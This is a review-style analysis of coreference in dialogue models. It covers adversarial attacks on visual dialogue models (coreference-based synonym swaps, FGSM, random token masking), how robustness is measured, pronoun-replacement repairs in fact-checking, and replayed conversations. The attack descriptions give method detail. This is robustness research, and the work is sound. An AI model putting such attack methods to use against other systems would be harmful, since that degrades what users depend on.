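| Student, three rounds | 59.30 | 55.44 | 3.86 |

Under attack, the three-round student beat the teacher by 2.84 points, which Kang and colleagues point out is a large margin, but it was already 2.75 points ahead before the attack. Only 0.09 points of its lead could come from greater resistance, and with 97 questions, a change of about nine points in one question's score would make that difference. The other three students lost slightly more points than the teacher did. Self-training made most of the students better at these questions but not noticeably more robust to this attack.

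Even the 2.75-point lead isn't very secure. The student's score fell by 1.7 points between the first and second rounds, then rose by 2.4 in the third, so scores on such a small set seem to vary a lot.

Self-training did appear to help against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a white-box attack that shifts each number in the image's representation slightly in the direction that increases the model's error. At the strongest setting, the teacher's NDCG on the full validation set was 21.60 and the three-round student's was 45.43. Without an attack, their scores on each type of question differed by at most 2.3 points.

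Kang and colleagues also tried a random token attack, which hides a random share of the words or word pieces in the history and fills the gaps with BERT's predictions. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Share hidden | Teacher | Points lost | Three-round student | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.69 | 1.86 | 57.25 | 2.05 |
| 20% | 52.86 | 3.69 | 55.10 | 4.20 |
| 30% | 49.41 | 7.14 | 52.11 | 7.19 |
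| 40% | 45.04 | 11.51 | 48.00 | 11.30 |

The student stays between 2.2 and 3.0 points ahead throughout, so here too its advantage is roughly the one it started with.

The coreference attack lowers the teacher's performance about as much as random replacement at 20%. It probably changes far fewer words, which would mean that those words matter more than average. Five rounds of VisDial questions and answers contain about 45 words, and with the caption added, a 20% rate would hide ten or so. A single coreference chain would rarely have that many mentions in such a short text. However, BERT will often guess a hidden word correctly, especially if it is "the" or "is", so random replacement changes fewer than 20% of the words. Kang and colleagues don't report a corresponding rate for the coreference attack, so the two can't be compared per changed word.

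Random replacement is also not constrained to preserve meaning. BERT could replace "dog" with "cat" or "yes" with "no", so some of the lower scores may come from sensible responses to a changed conversation.

Agarwal and colleagues' models gained at most about four points from the history, so a four-point loss under the coreference attack may have removed much of the benefit that the teacher got from it. The comparison is rough because the models differ and MCA-I was trained without a history. But the teacher lost 11.5 points at the 40% rate, far more than the history added for any of the MCA models, which suggests that a badly corrupted history can be worse than none.

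### Differences from word-level attacks

The coreference attack takes its replacements from the same kind of vectors as TextFooler, so the two can make similar word substitutions. They differ in how they choose which words to change and in how much information they get from the model while choosing.

| | Coreference attack | TextFooler and BERT-Attack, as used on VisDial questions |
|---|---|---|
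| Target words | Words in the history that the resolver links to the question | Words whose removal most lowers the score of the right answer |
| Replacement | The nearest neighbor | The candidate that does the most damage |
| Queries to the model | None while choosing edits | About 20 per question for TextFooler, 5 for BERT-Attack |
| Constraints | Closeness of the two words | Stop list, part of speech and sentence similarity |
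| End of the procedure | No linked words remain | The top answer changes, or no words remain |

The coreference attack doesn't search for the most harmful edits, so the four-point loss measures only the effect of one fixed set of edits. Trying several replacements for each linked word and keeping the most harmful one would presumably cause a larger loss. It would also change the meaning more often, given what Kang and colleagues noticed about the more distant synonyms.

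The coreference attack also has looser constraints. Its description includes no check on part of speech or whole-sentence similarity, and Kang and colleagues give no human ratings of the altered histories. Even with both checks, about one in seven of Yu and Rieser's successful attacks failed to clearly preserve the answer. The coreference attack uses only the closest neighbor, which is an advantage, but without ratings it is unclear how many of the 97 questions kept their right answer.

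The experiments also lack a control that would show whether coreference matters. The attack may work because it replaces the antecedents of the question, or only because it puts slightly odd words into the history. Replacing the same number of unlinked nouns with their nearest neighbors from the same vectors could separate these explanations. The random token attack doesn't separate them, because it changes both which words are replaced and where the new words come from.

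### A higher score for BLIP-2

In March 2024, Yu and colleagues reported running the coreference attack on a version of BLIP-2 that used OPT, a 2022 language model with 2.7 billion parameters. They did not train the model on VisDial, and it ranked the 100 candidate answers by the probability it assigned to each. Its NDCG was 13.9 before the attack and 16.8 after.

Yu and colleagues suggest that large language models understand text well enough for the synonyms to help them interpret the dialogue history, and conclude that such models are robust against the attack. This argument has several problems.

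A change that preserves meaning should barely affect a robust model's answers or score. BLIP-2's score changed by a fifth, proportionally about three times as much as that of Kang and colleagues' teacher model, and in the opposite direction.

The synonyms also seem unlikely to have added any information. In the one example that Yu and colleagues print, the attack changes "how many are adults?" and "1 adults" in the history to "how many are grownup?" and "1 grownup". As a noun, "grownup" should be plural in the question, so the attack makes the grammar worse there, although "1 grownup" is better than "1 adults". Neither change gives the model new information about the people in the picture. Replacing "it" with "the dog" could add information to a history, but this attack cannot make that kind of replacement.

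BLIP-2's starting score is very low. A model that ordered the candidates at random would have an expected NDCG of at most K on a question with K acceptable candidates, so at most about 10 on a question with ten. BLIP-2 ranked the human's answer first for 15.9% of questions, which is better than chance, but for more than three quarters of questions that answer wasn't in its top ten. A score this low can't fall much and could easily rise by accident. After the attack, BLIP-2 scored higher than any of the unattacked systems in Yu and colleagues' comparison, the best of which scored 16.5. Switching to a version of OPT with 6.7 billion parameters had added only 0.3 points.

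In a study of newer models, *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) found a strong positive correlation between how well models do a task and how consistently they answer equivalent versions of the same input. This is another reason to doubt that BLIP-2, which was far from mastering this task, would be robust. By the same reasoning, a current multimodal model that handles VisDial well might resist the attack better than either BLIP-2 or the ViLBERT-based models, but we can't tell from either set of scores.

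Yu and colleagues also used the general validation set instead of VisDialConv. Most of the general set's questions don't need the history, so for most of them the attack changes text that should make no difference. But VisDial has relevance ratings for 2,064 validation questions, and an average gain of 2.9 points over that many is probably a real shift in how the model ranks answers rather than luck.

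The shift may not reflect better understanding, though. The odd wording might have pushed the model toward short, generic answers, which NDCG rewards. R@1 and reciprocal rank would help check this, but Yu and colleagues report only NDCG for the attacked model.

BLIP-2's response to the image attack raises a similar doubt. Its NDCG fell only from 13.9 to 13.5 under the strongest distortion, which Yu and colleagues credit to its training on large image collections. But a model that made little use of the picture would be just as stable. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a similar case in language models under pressure from users skeptical of science. A Qwen model registered the skepticism and held its position, while a Mistral model looked equally steady because it never clearly registered the skepticism.

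### Average scores and individual answers

All the results for the coreference attack are averages, and very different patterns can produce the same average. The teacher's average loss of 3.95 points on 97 questions could come from every question losing about four points, from four questions falling from nearly 100 to zero, or from twelve questions losing 60 points each while eight others gained 42 each, with the remaining questions unchanged in the last two cases. The attack slightly disturbs every ranking in the first case, but in the third it changes about a fifth of them a great deal, often for the better.

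Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured how much of this happens in recent models. They took questions from standard tests and put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of them. The made-up words contain no information, so a reliable model should answer as before. For each question i, they estimated the change Δᵢ in the model's chance of answering correctly, and then calculated three numbers:

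- The average change, (1/N) Σ Δᵢ, in which gains and losses cancel.
- Instability, (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|, in which they don't.
- Worst-tail degradation, the average loss among the 10% of questions that suffered most.

MMLU-Pro and GPQA, in the table below, are two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model and test | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
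|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro didn't change, but its chance of answering correctly fell by about 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 8.5 points higher on GPQA with meaningless text in front of the questions. These results make BLIP-2's gain of 2.9 look less like evidence of language understanding.

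Some of these changes would happen without any added text, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Zhang and colleagues therefore collected 20 answers per question with the made-up words and 20 without. They estimated how much instability chance alone would produce and subtracted it from the last two measures. They also warn against overinterpreting stable results when the starting score is low. GPT-4.1 had an instability of only 1.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, but its starting score was 3.8%.

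Different questions changed for each model. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00. The same could be true of Kang and colleagues' models, so the nearly equal losses of the teacher and the three-round student don't show that the two failed on the same questions.

Accuracy also doesn't measure changes from one wrong answer to another. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), one kind of change to the prompt led both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 Nano to switch about 19.5% of their answers. Qwen's accuracy fell less (6 points, compared with 8 for GPT-4.1 Nano) because more of its switches were between wrong answers.

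Adding made-up words is very different from a coreference attack, because the question doesn't refer to anything in them. In a further test of GPT-5.4, Zhang and colleagues came closer to a dialogue by adding 20 turns of conversation in which the model answered other questions from the same dataset. Of the four kinds of irrelevant text they tried, this one produced the most instability.

Most of their results come from models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. When GPT-5.4 could reason even a little, its instability and its worst losses both dropped sharply. At the high setting, it had largely stopped making calculation errors, but it still sometimes applied the wrong rule or solved a different problem from the one asked.

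## Replacing pronouns with the names they stand for

Replacing a pronoun with its antecedent turns "it" into "the dog", which the coreference attack cannot do. If the antecedent is correct, this is the cleanest way to edit a referring expression without changing the meaning. The results are also fairly easy to interpret. A model that had already worked out what "it" meant gains little from seeing the name, so a large gain suggests that the model had trouble with the pronoun.

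Engineers also replace pronouns with names as a repair. Conversational question-answering systems, for example, often rewrite a user's question so that it makes sense without the earlier turns. The repair has been studied in more detail in dialogue fact-checking, where a program takes a claim from a conversation, searches Wikipedia for evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. *DialFact* (2021) introduced a test set for this task, built from an existing collection of conversations grounded in Wikipedia. *BiCon-Gate* (Park and Zubiaga, 2026) found at least one pronoun in 42.1% of the claims in that test set.

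### Better retrieval, slightly worse verdicts

Chamoun, Saeidi and Vlachos (2023), in *Automated Fact-Checking in Dialogue*, tried the repair on a fact-checker built from models from 2020 and 2021. They ran a coreference resolver, SpanBERT, on the conversation and the claim together, then replaced each later mention of the same person or thing with the first mention. "He was born in 1942" might become "Paul McCartney was born in 1942". The table shows the results at each stage. Recall is the share of relevant documents or sentences that the system found.

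| Stage | Measure | Original claim | Mentions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding documents | Recall | 56.85% | 67.0% |
| Selecting sentences | Recall in the top five | 44.06% | 42.71% |
| Verdict from the selected sentences | Accuracy | 54.19% | 53.86% |
| Verdict from the correct evidence | Accuracy | 58.73% | 58.60% |

Park and Zubiaga swap two labels when they cite this result. In the original paper, verification accuracy fell from 54.19 to 53.86 and evidence selection fell from 44.06 to 42.71. Replacing pronouns therefore reduced evidence selection by 1.35 points and verification accuracy by only 0.33.

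These losses are small enough that they could be noise, but Chamoun and colleagues saw the same pattern when a GPT-2-based model rewrote the whole claim to make it self-contained. Document recall rose to 59.56%, while sentence recall fell to 42.12% and accuracy on the selected sentences fell to 53.67%.

They blame wrong antecedents, which do more harm at some stages than at others. A search for "He was born in 1942" contains almost no useful information, so a wrong name does little harm and the right name helps a lot. When the system selects sentences, a wrong name leads it to a similar sentence in the wrong person's article. A wrong name can also change the correct verdict, because evidence that supports a claim about Paul McCartney doesn't support the same claim about somebody else.

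A little algebra shows how accurate the resolver has to be. Let *u* be a stage's success rate with the pronoun left in, *r* its rate with the right name and *w* its rate with a wrong name. If the resolver is right with probability *p*, replacement helps when

*p·r* + (1 − *p*)·*w* > *u*, or equivalently *p* > (*u* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*).

A resolver that replaces pronouns with names can be accurate enough to help with search but not with verification. As an invented example, suppose a search succeeds 20% of the time with the pronoun, 80% with the right name and 15% with a wrong one. Replacement then helps if the resolver is right more than about 8% of the time. Suppose also that a verifier given the correct evidence succeeds 60% of the time with the pronoun, 62% with the right name and 30% with a wrong one. Here, replacement helps only if the resolver is right more than about 94% of the time.

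Even for searching, Chamoun and colleagues found a method that worked better than replacement. They left the claim unchanged and retrieved the ten best documents for it, plus the single best document for each earlier turn, which gave a document recall of 81.9%. This method needs no resolver, and it also helps when a name is ambiguous, since a search for "Paul" alone could return an article on a pope.

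Replacing pronouns with their antecedents in the documents being searched can also help. *From Ambiguity to Accuracy* (2025) reports that this consistently improved retrieval across several embedding models.

### A gate for accepting rewrites

If wrong names cause the harm, a system could try to keep the good replacements and discard the rest. Park and Zubiaga's BiCon-Gate does this for each claim in four steps:

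1. Tidy the claim by expanding contractions and restoring punctuation and capital letters.
2. Find the pronouns that refer to something in the conversation. This excludes pronouns that refer to nothing and a "this" that points to something outside the text.
3. Have a coreference resolver called Maverick propose up to ten antecedents for each pronoun, and have Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, pick one. Put that antecedent in the pronoun's place.
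4. Score the rewrite. If the score reaches a threshold, use the rewrite, and otherwise go back to the original claim.

The score relies on a natural language inference model, which estimates the probability that one text entails another (if the one is true, the other must be) or contradicts it. Write D for the conversation together with the original claim, and R for the rewrite. Then

- *e* = min{P(D entails R), P(R entails D)}
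- *c* = max{P(D contradicts R), P(R contradicts D)}
- *sim* = the cosine similarity of the original claim and the rewrite
- *s* = 0.4*e* + 0.2*sim* + 0.4(1 − *c*)

The gate uses the lower entailment score and the higher contradiction score from the two directions, so a poor result in either direction lowers the overall score. Similarity gets less weight because it can miss a change of meaning. Park and Zubiaga used the validation set to choose thresholds of 0.5 for retrieval and 0.7 for verdicts.

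In one of Park and Zubiaga's examples, a speaker who has just mentioned Heartbreak Hotel says that the public "hated it at first". The rewrite replaces "it" with "heartbreak hotel" and scores 0.82. For comparison, they had another language model, Qwen2.5-14B, do all the editing from a single prompt. Its version of this claim left "it" in place and only added capitals and quotation marks. These changes can hardly have altered the meaning, but the version scored 0.54, below the verdict threshold. A rewrite therefore seems to score higher for being explicit as well as for being faithful.

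This makes one of their findings harder to interpret. The gate accepted only 0.92% of Qwen's rewrites, which Park and Zubiaga take as a sign that such rewrites often drift from the original meaning. Some of the rejected rewrites may simply have kept their pronouns. The stronger evidence of drift is that verdicts got worse when the verifier had to use all of Qwen's rewrites, with macro-F1 falling from 61.09 to 56.93. (F1 combines precision and recall for one label, and macro-F1 is the average over the three labels.)

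The table compares the original claims with the pronoun replacements, with and without the gate.

| Test | Original claim | Always replaced | Replaced if the gate accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the top 180 passages (recall) | 73.89 | 76.54 | 76.53 |
| Evidence in the top passage (recall) | 53.51 | 55.53 | 55.58 |
| Verdict from the correct evidence (macro-F1) | 61.09 | 61.85 | 62.93 |
| Verdict from the top passage found (macro-F1) | 22.60 | 20.73 | 23.22 |
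| Verdict from the top passage found (accuracy) | 34.85 | 34.10 | 35.54 |

The gain in retrieval is much smaller than the ten-point gain in the 2023 experiment. One likely reason is that Park and Zubiaga's search query already included the conversation, so the name was usually in the query even when the claim had only a pronoun. The gate made no difference to retrieval, which is consistent with wrong names doing little harm there.

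With the correct evidence, replacement improved the verdicts, whereas Chamoun and colleagues had found a slight loss. Park and Zubiaga attribute the difference to their narrower edits. But when they ran the verifier on the claim alone, without earlier turns, ungated replacement lowered macro-F1 from 63.56 to 63.41. Oddly, the names didn't help even though the verifier's input left out the conversation, probably because the correct evidence makes it clear enough who "he" is. The original claim alone also scored higher than the gated claim with two turns of conversation (62.93). The gate still helped in the claim-only test, raising macro-F1 to 64.83.

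The last two rows are the most realistic, because a fact-checker in real use has to find its own evidence. Ungated replacement hurt performance here, mainly because the F1 for refuted claims fell from 15.99 to 9.57, and the gate recovered most of that loss. The test set has almost equal numbers of the three labels, so a program that always gave the same verdict would be right 33.3% of the time, and the best version of the system was right only 35.5% of the time. These results suggest the gate prevents some harm, but the system was too inaccurate to show how the gate would affect a fact-checker that worked.

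The gate can also accept a wrong name. To decide whether the conversation entails the rewrite, the inference model has to resolve the pronoun itself, and it can make the same mistake as the resolver. Park and Zubiaga ran no human study, so it is unclear how many of the accepted replacements were correct. The acceptance rate doesn't help much, because the gate must have accepted some rewrites in which there was no pronoun to replace. It accepted 46.6% of the rewrites in the test set, but only 44.3% of the claims contained a pronoun.

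### When the resolver is wrong

Porada and Cheung (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, measured how often Maverick picks the right antecedent when it has two candidates. They used ordinary texts as well as the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences written so that grammar alone doesn't show what the pronoun refers to. In one such sentence, Jim yells at Kevin "because he was so upset", and the reader needs to know something about yelling to tell who was upset. They compared Maverick with Llama 3.1 70B, prompted with 32 worked examples.

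| Texts | Maverick | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| OntoGUM (many genres, including web forums) | 90% | 84% |
| PreCo (English exams) | 94% | 88% |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 71% | 82% |

Automatic replacement based on Maverick would therefore insert the wrong name for perhaps one pronoun in ten in ordinary text, and more often when there are many candidates. In the invented example above, that error rate is easily low enough for searching but too high for verdicts. In an adversarial test, about a tenth of the edits meant to preserve meaning would change it.

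Llama also does better than the other system on the puzzles, which researchers had assumed to be the harder test, but worse on ordinary text. Porada uses this result in a wider argument about whether coreference benchmarks measure a single ability. If they did, systems should rank in much the same order on each benchmark. Among resolvers trained on the OntoNotes dataset, LinkAppend scored higher than LingMess on four of five other datasets, but lower on LitBank, a set of literary texts (64.3 against 65.5). Porada suggests that this is because LitBank marks only some kinds of mention, which favors a system that predicts fewer mentions.

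Part of the trouble is that the datasets disagree about what coreference is:

| Pair of expressions | Linked in OntoNotes? | Linked in PreCo? |
|---|---|---|
| "He" and "the teacher" in "He is the teacher" | No | Yes |
| Two uses of "trees" that mean trees in general | Usually not | Yes |
| A verb and a later noun phrase for the same event | Yes | No |

A coreference resolver learns the annotation rules of its training data. PreCo links "he" and "the teacher" in "He is the teacher", but OntoNotes doesn't count this as coreference. On PreCo's links of this kind, a LingMess model trained on OntoNotes had an F1 of 0.8, compared with 63.7 for one trained on PreCo. Because of this difference in rules, the low score is weak evidence that the model can't understand the sentence.

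These rules matter for replacement because two linked expressions may not be interchangeable. A program that followed PreCo's rules and replaced each mention with the first in its chain would turn "He is the teacher" into "He is he". Under OntoNotes' rules, "grew" and "the growth" can belong to one chain, so "Sales grew. The growth surprised investors" would become "Sales grew. Grew surprised investors." Porada and Cheung call coreference and substitutability "related but distinct concepts". These disputes are unlikely to affect an ordinary "he" that stands for a named person, but they are more likely to affect an "it" that stands for an event. A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a resolver's replacements will read correctly.

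### When the pronoun has no single right answer

A resolver can also fail by giving an answer where there isn't one. *AmbiCoref* (Yuan, Malaviya and Yatskar, 2023) pairs ambiguous sentences with clearer ones. In "Abby told Brittney that she upset Courtney", "she" could be Abby or Brittney, but with "hugged" in place of "upset", most readers take "she" to be Abby. People were less sure about the ambiguous sentences, while most of the resolvers tested behaved almost the same on both kinds. A program that used one of these resolvers would write "Abby" into the ambiguous sentence too, adding a definite claim that the original didn't make.

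Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) used the same dataset in *CORRECT-DETECT* to test whether language models can resolve the clear sentences and notice the ambiguous ones. They tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024, on 962 clear sentences and 968 ambiguous ones, each with a question such as "Who upset Courtney?" They also tried o3, a reasoning model from 2025, with two of the prompts.

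The last column of the table adds the two scores. A model that always answered "ambiguous" would get a sum of 100, and so would one that resolved every clear sentence and never noticed an ambiguity. Only sums above 100 are evidence that a model can tell clear sentences from ambiguous ones.

| Who answered, and the prompt | Clear sentences resolved | Ambiguity noticed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 78.5% | 155 |
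| Llama 3.1, question only | 90.3% | 3.7% | 94 |
| Llama 3.1, think step by step | 42.9% | 75.2% | 118 |
| GPT-4o, question only | 87.7% | 22.9% | 111 |
| GPT-4o, say "Ambiguous" if it is | 41.9% | 83.4% | 125 |
| GPT-4o, is there enough context? | 37.3% | 89.7% | 127 |
| GPT-4o, can the ambiguity be resolved? | 5.2% | 99.6% | 105 |
| o3, say "Ambiguous" if it is | 41.6% | 73.2% | 115 |
| o3, is there enough context? | 36.0% | 84.5% | 121 |

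The prompts mostly changed how often the models answered "ambiguous". One prompt implied there was ambiguity by asking GPT-4o whether "the ambiguity" could be resolved, and GPT-4o nearly always answered that there was. Shore and colleagues conclude that models can resolve references or detect ambiguity but can't do both at once, and they suspect that training rewards guessing confidently over admitting doubt.

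The gap between the models and people is less certain than it looks in the table. People could answer "definitely Abby", "probably Abby" or "mostly ambiguous". Shore and colleagues counted "probably" as correct on the clear sentences and as noticing the ambiguity on the others, so people got credit for hedging on both. The models had no such option in the prompts that mentioned ambiguity or doubt, which asked for either a name or the word "ambiguous". If "probably" counts as doubt on both kinds of sentence, people resolved only 50.9% of the clear ones, and the sum of their two scores drops to 129, barely above GPT-4o's best.

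Shore and colleagues note that even the "clear" sentences lean toward one reading without ruling out the other, so "ambiguous" is sometimes a defensible answer. The finding that holds up best, and is most relevant to replacement, is that both models usually picked a person when nobody mentioned ambiguity.

These models are no longer current, and recent work on the problem doesn't always use newer ones. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, November 2026) trained and tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on asking questions about ambiguous references in shopping conversations.

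### What people have to check

A changed output should count as an error only after people have confirmed that the original pronoun had one clear referent and that the edit didn't change the right answer. An automatic score can't replace this check, as the Heartbreak Hotel example shows, and neither can a resolver that always supplies a name.

One group of readers should see the original text with the whole conversation and any picture. They say what the pronoun refers to, or mark it "unclear", and then answer the question. A second group does the same for the edited text. The groups should be separate because someone who has just read "the dog" will carry that reading over to "it". In fact-checking, the readers also need the evidence, and their answer is the verdict. If both groups choose the same referent and answer, a model that answers the two versions differently is probably wrong on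 one of them.

Each item needs several readers. In Shore and colleagues' data, one reader's answer matched the intended reading of a clear sentence about 77% of the time, even when "probably" answers counted as matches. If readers erred independently, a majority of three would match about 86% of the time and a majority of five about 91%. The true figures are probably lower, because a sentence that confuses one reader tends to confuse others.

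Items that readers call unclear are still useful, but the right response to them is a clarifying question. Khebour and Krishnaswamy give a model 1 point for naming the right object, subtract 1 for a wrong one and subtract 0.1 for each question it asks. With two equally likely objects, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking one question that identifies the right one and then answering scores 0.9. When the reference is already clear, the same question lowers the score by 0.1. About two thirds of the references in their test set needed no question, so a model that always asked would also do badly.

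## Changing the history around an unchanged pronoun

As in the conversation about the dog and the cat, changing an earlier turn can break a pronoun's link to its antecedent. This also happens by accident when researchers replay a recorded conversation to a model and replace the human answers with the model's own, because the next recorded question may refer to something that only the human answer mentioned. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) measured how often this happens and tried to repair the questions. *MORTAR* (Guo, Aleti and colleagues, 2024) changed the history on purpose by shuffling, deleting and repeating whole questions.

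### How a model's own answer removes an antecedent

Li and colleagues used QuAC, a dataset of conversations in which one person asks questions about a passage they can't see and another answers from it. One conversation opens with "What was Frenzal Rhomb's first song?" The human answer is "Punch in the Face", and the next question is "How did it fare?"

The usual test gives the model the human's earlier answers, whatever the model itself said. Write P for the passage, Qᵢ for the recorded questions, Gᵢ for the human ("gold") answers and Aᵢ for the model's answers. The two ways to run the test are then

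- gold history: Aᵢ = M(P, Q₁, G₁, …, Qᵢ₋₁, Gᵢ₋₁, Qᵢ)
- predicted history: Aᵢ = M(P, Q₁, A₁, …, Qᵢ₋₁, Aᵢ₋₁, Qᵢ)

Predicted history is more realistic in one respect, since a deployed model has no access to the human answers. But in the Frenzal Rhomb conversation, the model's response to the first question was that it could not answer, so the song's title was missing from the history when the unchanged second question was asked. A reader could still take "it" to mean the band's first song, but would no longer know which song to look for in the passage.

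Li and colleagues read 100 QuAC conversations in which ExCorD, the best of their four models, had supplied the answers. They judged that 23% of the questions had become invalid, and sorted these into three groups:

| Problem | Share of invalid questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved coreference | 44.0% | "How did it fare?" with no song named |
| Incoherence | 39.1% | "Did he retire after his mumps diagnosis?" when no earlier turn mentions mumps |
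| Correct answer changed | 16.9% | "What happened following this change in crew?" after an answer about a different change |

Broken references therefore affected about one question in ten. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the last example also involves reference. In the human answer, one musician had returned to a band, while in the model's answer, another had left, so "this change in crew" still has an antecedent but refers to a different event.

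About half of the unresolved references followed a model answer that was acceptable or merely shorter than the human's. In 37.0% of cases, the previous question was open-ended and the model gave a correct answer that differed from the human's. In another 13.6%, the human answer was longer, and the next question referred to the extra part. Wrong answers caused 39.8% of the unresolved references, and mistaken refusals to answer caused the remaining 9.5%.

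A person talking to the model would rarely ask these questions. For example, few people would ask how "it" fared after the model said "I can't answer that". The pronouns lose their antecedents because the questions were written in reply to other answers and then replayed. A model that fails on such a question hasn't necessarily misread anything. However, someone who can edit the stored history could deliberately remove an antecedent by changing one of the model's earlier answers.

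### Finding and repairing the broken questions

The detection rule compares what a coreference resolver makes of the question in the two histories:

1. Build two texts from the background, the recent turns and the current question, one with the human answers and one with the model's answers.
2. Run the resolver on both, and list the people and things that the question's mentions refer to. Leave out names, which need no antecedent.
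3. Accept the question if both lists have the same length and each pair of entries matches. Otherwise, flag it.

Two entries match if the first mentions in their chains share at least one word. Li and colleagues chose this loose test because a model can describe the same person slightly differently. In one example, the human answer is "An elderly Chinese lady and a little boy", the model's is "elderly Chinese lady", and the next question asks whether "she" is carrying something. Requiring an exact match would needlessly flag this question. But the loose test would treat "their first album" and "their second album" as the same thing.

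When Li and colleagues checked 100 conversations by hand, the rule detected invalid questions with a precision and a recall of 72%. Many false alarms involved the main character of the passage. The resolver sometimes failed to link "he" to this person, although the passage gave the model enough information to identify him.

The first repair edits the question to use the name from the human conversation, so "How did it fare?" should become "How did Punch in the Face fare?" Fact-checking systems make the same kind of edit to claims. The second repair replaces the question with its counterpart from CANARD, a dataset in which people rewrote QuAC's questions so that they make sense alone.

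Both repairs can go wrong. The in-place edit produced a correct self-contained question for 68% of the correctly flagged questions. Most of the failures were ungrammatical. In one, an earlier answer said that Phil Spector once "pulled a gun", and the program changed "Did they arrest him for doing this?" to "Did they arrest Phillip Harvey Spector for doing pulled?" because the resolver had linked "this" to the verb "pulled".

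CANARD's rewritten questions are grammatical but often include too much detail. For example, CANARD rewrites "Did he go on to any other notable matches?" as a question about Mohammad Amir's matches "besides on 9 November 2009". The added date led the model to answer with a tour later in 2009. With the original wording, the model correctly named a Test series in 2010.

### Scores, rankings and human judgment

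To find out which kind of test was most realistic, Li and colleagues had people talk to four models from 2019 to 2021 and judge the answers. They collected 1,446 conversations with 15,059 question-answer pairs. The automatic scores in the table are F1, which here measures word overlap with the human answer. The last row is the percentage of answers that people judged correct, so it can be compared with the F1 scores only by how each ranks the models.

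| Test | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold history | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| Predicted history | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| Predicted history, questions edited in place | 54.5 | 48.2 | 57.3 | 61.9 |
| Predicted history, CANARD questions | 54.2 | 47.8 | 57.1 | 61.7 |
| Conversations with people (accuracy) | 82.6 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |

Switching to predicted history lowered the models' scores by 6.5 to 15.3 points, and the repairs recovered almost none of that loss. Editing in place raised ExCorD's score by 0.7 points and lowered GraphFlow's by 1.4. About 10% of questions had a broken reference, the rule found roughly 72% of them, and 68% of the edits were correct, so the method properly repaired about 5% of all questions. Even if each repair had added 20 points to a question's score, the average would have risen by only one point.

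Most of the drop must therefore have other causes. The human answers probably also help by showing which part of the passage the conversation has reached. GraphFlow's main problem seems to have been recognizing unanswerable questions. It identified 59.3% of them with gold history but only 33.0% with its own answers in the history.

The rankings support using predicted history more clearly than they support editing the questions. Testing with gold history ranks GraphFlow above BERT, whereas people ranked it slightly below, and all three tests with predicted history match the human order. Editing the questions does not further improve the overall ranking, and it moves the scores for HAM and ExCorD further from human judgment. People found the two about equally good (87.8% and 87.9%), but the gap between their scores was 2.3 points with gold history, 4.0 with predicted history and 4.6 with edited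 questions.

Li and colleagues also compared pairs of models on each passage and counted how often each automatic test gave the same winner as human evaluation. Editing in place had the highest agreement for most pairs, but plain predicted history had higher agreement when GraphFlow was compared with HAM or ExCorD. No automatic test reached 70% agreement for any pair, where chance agreement would be about 50%.

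Part of the remaining disagreement arises because people asked different questions depending on what the model said. Between 33% and 35% of their questions to BERT, HAM and ExCorD were unanswerable, compared with 20% in QuAC. They also asked more open questions such as "What else is interesting?", which are easy to answer. Repairing the pronouns in a recorded question can't reproduce these differences in what people ask.

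### Replayed conversations in 2026

Users of current models also refer to what the model wrote. In a chat log that Huang and colleagues reproduce, a user asks for references and then complains, "The second one is not working." Without the model's list, nobody can tell which reference the user means.

Yet removing a model's earlier replies doesn't always do harm. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced every reply before the last one with "Acknowledged" and replayed the same user messages. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on tasks such as math and coding. The average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the replies did little harm because each user message revealed another piece of an instruction written in advance, so the messages had little reason to refer to the replies.

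An average this small can also hide losses on the messages that did refer to a reply, because the experiment didn't analyze those messages separately. Nor does the average account for how a real user would have reacted to "Acknowledged", as the paper states.

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether models follow several instructions at once, avoids broken references by adapting the user's messages as each conversation is built. One model plans the user's turns and another writes the replies. Before each later user turn, the planning model rewrites the planned message to fit the actual replies. A program checks that the rewrite keeps every number and quoted phrase from the instructions, and restores the planned message if any are missing.

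The finished history then stayed the same for all 14 models, and only the last reply was scored. No model could break a link with its own answer, but the test also doesn't measure how well models cope with their own earlier answers. *OmniAssistBench* (2026), a test with video and audio, compares the two conditions by replacing a model's earlier replies with correct ones. Scores for the open models sometimes improved, but not always clearly.

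Models' mistakes tend to follow earlier mistakes. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from real patients' questions, GPT-5 was wrong 38.6% of the time after a wrong answer and 6.3% of the time after a right one. Some of that gap may exist because some conversations are harder throughout. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) addresses the cause more directly by having GPT-4o classify failed conversations. GPT-4o attributed more than 70% of the errors to the tested model's previous responses. Neither result shows how many of these errors involved a pronoun or phrase that had lost its referent.

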